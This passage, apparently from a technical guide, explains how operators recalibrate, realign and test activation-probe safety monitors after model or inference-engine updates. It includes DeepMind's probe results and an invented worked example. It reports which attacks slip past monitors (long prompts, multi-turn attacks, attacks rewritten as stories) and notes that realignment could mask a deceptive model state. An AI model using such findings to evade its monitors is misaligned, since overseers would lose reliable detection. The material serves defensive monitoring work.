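| Promised maximum | Benign prompts | Threshold | Average share of benign prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 (the minimum) | Highest score | 0.33% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 84th-highest score | 0.84% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 (the minimum) | Highest score | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 5th-highest score | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 84th-highest score | 0.08% |

The minimum meets the guarantee but uses only about a third of the allowed amount. The prompts must be independent of each other as well as typical of live traffic, so ten nearly identical requests from one user count for little more than one.

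### Predicting which monitors will fail

An operator with dozens of monitors may not have time to test them all after every update. Duan trained models to predict how much AUROC each frozen probe would lose, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. That information included the type of update, the monitor, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes were in the original activations.

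The alternative was a lookup table that predicts the average loss in similar past cases, such as all LoRA updates at the same layer. Duan compared the best predictor with the best of eight lookup tables, each time holding back part of the data. The table below gives the average rank correlation between predicted and actual changes.

| Held back from training | Best lookup table | Best predictor | Gain |
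|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One monitor | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |

Duan set a target in advance that the predictor should gain at least 0.05 in two of the four tests, and it did so in three. It fell short in the test on an unfamiliar model, which is the situation anyone applying this predictor to another model would face. The comparison also slightly favours the predictor, because Duan chose it as the best of 16 combinations of method and inputs but chose the table it was compared with from only eight.

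When Duan re-tested the 30% of cases with the highest predicted risk, the predictor identified up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives. The predictor can help operators decide what to test first, but it can't replace testing, because its predictions were off by about 0.025 on average, half the size of the drop that Duan counts as large. An operator with few past updates to learn from can start with a simple table of losses by type of update and type of monitor.

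### Repairs from cheapest to dearest

The easiest repair is to reset the threshold, which requires only benign prompts. This is the right choice when AUROC hasn't dropped. When AUROC has dropped too, the results are mixed. In another test on Llama-3.1-8B in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, resetting the threshold improved accuracy in eight of twelve combinations of layer and random seed but lowered it in four. Accuracy can fall because a threshold that meets a false-alarm target isn't necessarily the most accurate one.

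Realignment is the next step. The operator takes unlabelled prompts, pairs each one's new activation h′ with its stored old activation h, and fits a map that brings the new activations close to the old ones:

h ≈ Ah′ + c

The frozen probe then reads Ah′ + c instead of h′. For a linear probe, this adds no computation in operation because the operator can build the map into the probe, as with a probe moved between models. The new weights are Aᵀw and the new bias is w·c + b. If the map comes from least squares, predicting the old scores directly from the new activations gives the same result and requires estimating 4,097 numbers instead of almost 17 million. With fewer than 4,097 prompts, many sets of weights fit the old scores perfectly, so the operator has to add a penalty on large weights.

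Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. Duan fitted the realignment map on prompts separate from the test prompts. As controls, Duan tried random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs, which made the probes much worse.

A case counted as repaired if it regained at least half of its lost AUROC or ended above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for a deployed monitor. For example, a monitor whose AUROC fell from 0.95 to 0.75 and then rose to 0.85 would count as repaired. If scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal spread, its recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be about 19%, down from 50% originally. At an AUROC of 0.71, which would also count as repaired, recall would be about 6%.

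The repairs were often much better than the bar required. The privacy monitor, which needed repair in 51 of 54 cases, had lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUROC. Realignment brought it back to 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. The harmfulness monitor needed repair in 27 cases and returned to 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 originally. These are Duan's best label-free results, so an operator without labels to choose between maps might do slightly worse. AUROC also doesn't show whether recall at a low false-positive rate recovered equally well.

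Realignment is risky for a monitor meant to detect a state of the model, such as deception. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model deceptive on prompts where it used to be honest. The map is trained to turn the new activations on those prompts into the old, honest ones, so the monitor could miss the deception. The labels for Duan's four monitors described the prompts, which fine-tuning doesn't change.

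If realignment fails, the operator can collect a few labels from the updated model and fit a small correction, such as a new scale and bias for each topic or a combination of several existing scores. Full retraining comes last, because it needs a complete set of labels and a new threshold, and its scores are no longer comparable with the old ones. Duan's study can't show how well these options work, because realignment was always enough to meet the bar. The study also tested recalibrating the scores as the next step after realignment, but an increasing recalibration can't raise AUROC, so that step could never have met the bar on its own.

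Das and Fioretto, cited by Shire and Kim, found that probes trained on Qwen2.5-7B were less accurate at most layers of its instruction-tuned version, and advised going straight to retraining after fine-tuning. But when Shire and Kim examined the same update, the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold stayed within a factor of two of its original value. An operator can therefore reasonably first try repairs that take less work than retraining, provided that tests on labelled prompts confirm that they work.

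### Production practice at Google DeepMind

Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyber misuse by changing the inputs while keeping the model fixed. Their results show which prompts a replay set has to contain, but not how the probes respond to a new version of Gemini.

The next table compares a linear probe that averages over all tokens with the probe selected for further experiments. The selected probe computes a weighted average over each window of ten tokens and outputs the highest one, so a long stretch of harmless text can't dilute a short harmful request.

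| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% |
| False alarms on long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% |
| Missed short attacks | 13.69% | 8.58% |
| Missed long attacks | 99.13% | 3.03% |
| Missed attacks spread over several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% |
| Missed attacks rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 42.46% |

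The linear probe missed almost every attack hidden in a long prompt, though it would seem usable if tested only on short prompts. Training another type of probe on long prompts also solved this problem, but it took 22 times as many resources as training on short ones.

To set thresholds, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates. They gave a weight of 50 to false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 to missed attacks, and 2 to false alarms on harmless security questions. An earlier version gave missed attacks a weight of 1. Under those weights, the selected type of probe raised false alarms on only 0.21% of ordinary short prompts but missed 16.71% of short attacks, about twice as many as in the table. Part of the difference may come from the choice of probe, since they also used the weights to choose which of 100 training runs to keep.

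They also set the thresholds on 8,283 ordinary prompts that contained no coding requests and tested them on 33,132 prompts that were all about coding. This estimates performance on unfamiliar traffic better than a random split would. An operator can do the same by testing each new threshold on traffic from a product or period that wasn't used to set it.

Combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash made the system more accurate. The probe accepts prompts with very low scores, flags those with very high scores, and passes the rest to Flash. The combination sent fewer than a tenth of prompts to Flash and had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. A monitor of this kind has two thresholds to check after an update. Tracking the share of prompts passed to the larger model also helps detect a shift in the scores without labels, because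 such a shift usually changes that share.

### A worked case

The numbers in this example are invented. A company uses a linear probe that reads the last token to monitor prompts for cyber attacks. It upgrades its inference engine, and the new version computes in an 8-bit format by default. The replay set includes 10,000 benign prompts for setting thresholds, 6,000 unlabelled prompts for fitting repairs, and a test group of 5,000 benign prompts and 400 attacks. Sixty of the attacks are in prompts longer than 10,000 tokens. The company has decided in advance that overall recall may fall by at most 3 percentage points, and recall for any one group by at most 5.

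Two runs of the old engine differ by 0.009 in relative distance, and two of the 5,400 test verdicts flip. On the new engine, the token codes match and every activation is closest to the right layer, but the relative distance rises to 0.04. Turning off the 8-bit format brings it back to 0.009. The read point is therefore correct, and the new format causes the increase. The company wants to keep the format because it makes the service faster.

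Scores have fallen by about 0.3 on every short prompt and by widely varying amounts on long prompts. In the test group, 43 verdicts change from yes to no and 2 from no to yes, which gives a McNemar statistic of 37. Recall falls from 86% to 79.5%, a loss of 6.5 points (95% interval 4 to 9), so the company can't leave the monitor as it is.

| | Old engine | New engine, old threshold | New threshold | Realigned |
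|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign prompts flagged, of 5,000 | 42 | 27 | 43 | 41 |
| Short attacks caught, of 340 | 292 | 281 | 291 | 291 |
| Long attacks caught, of 60 | 52 | 37 | 42 | 51 |

The company first resets the threshold to the 84th-highest score among the 10,000 benign prompts. This restores the results on short prompts, but the monitor still misses ten long attacks that it used to catch, and it catches no new ones. The mid-p value for ten changes that are all losses is 0.001, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The frozen probe's AUROC on long prompts has fallen from 0.97 to 0.92, so a separate threshold for them wouldn't be enough. New probes, one trained on the old activations and one on the new, both reach 0.97, which means the new activations still contain the signal, but in a different direction.

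Realignment on the 6,000 unlabelled prompts brings the number of long attacks caught back up to 51 of the 60. Overall recall is 85.5%, half a point below the original, with a 95% interval from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 0.9. This meets the limit for overall recall. The monitor misses two long attacks it originally caught and catches one it originally missed, but with only 60 examples, the true loss on long attacks could be as large as 7 points. About 180 long attacks would be enough to determine whether recall on them has fallen too far, if verdicts kept changing at the same rate.

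The company deploys the new engine and uses the realigned probe on short prompts. It sends every long prompt to a second classifier until it has collected more examples of long attacks.

### What to record

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* recommends that a test which finds no change should state how large a change could still be hidden. In the worked case, that figure determined the decision about long prompts. An operator can calculate it, and compare later readings with earlier ones, only with a sufficiently detailed record:

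- A checksum of the model's weights, any adapters and the compression method, since the model's name may stay the same after an update.
- The tokenizer, the chat template and the exact token codes of the replay prompts.
- The layer, the place within the layer, the token positions and the pooling rule.
- The engine and GPU software versions, the GPU model and number of GPUs, the number format, the batch size and the caching settings.
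- The probe's weights, bias and stored means and deviations, along with any realignment map.
- Every threshold, with its target false-positive rate, the confidence level and the benign prompts behind it.
- The activation, score and verdict for each replay prompt.
- Which prompts the operator used for fitting, for setting thresholds and for testing.
- Error rates for each group of prompts, with the number of examples and the largest loss that the test could have missed.
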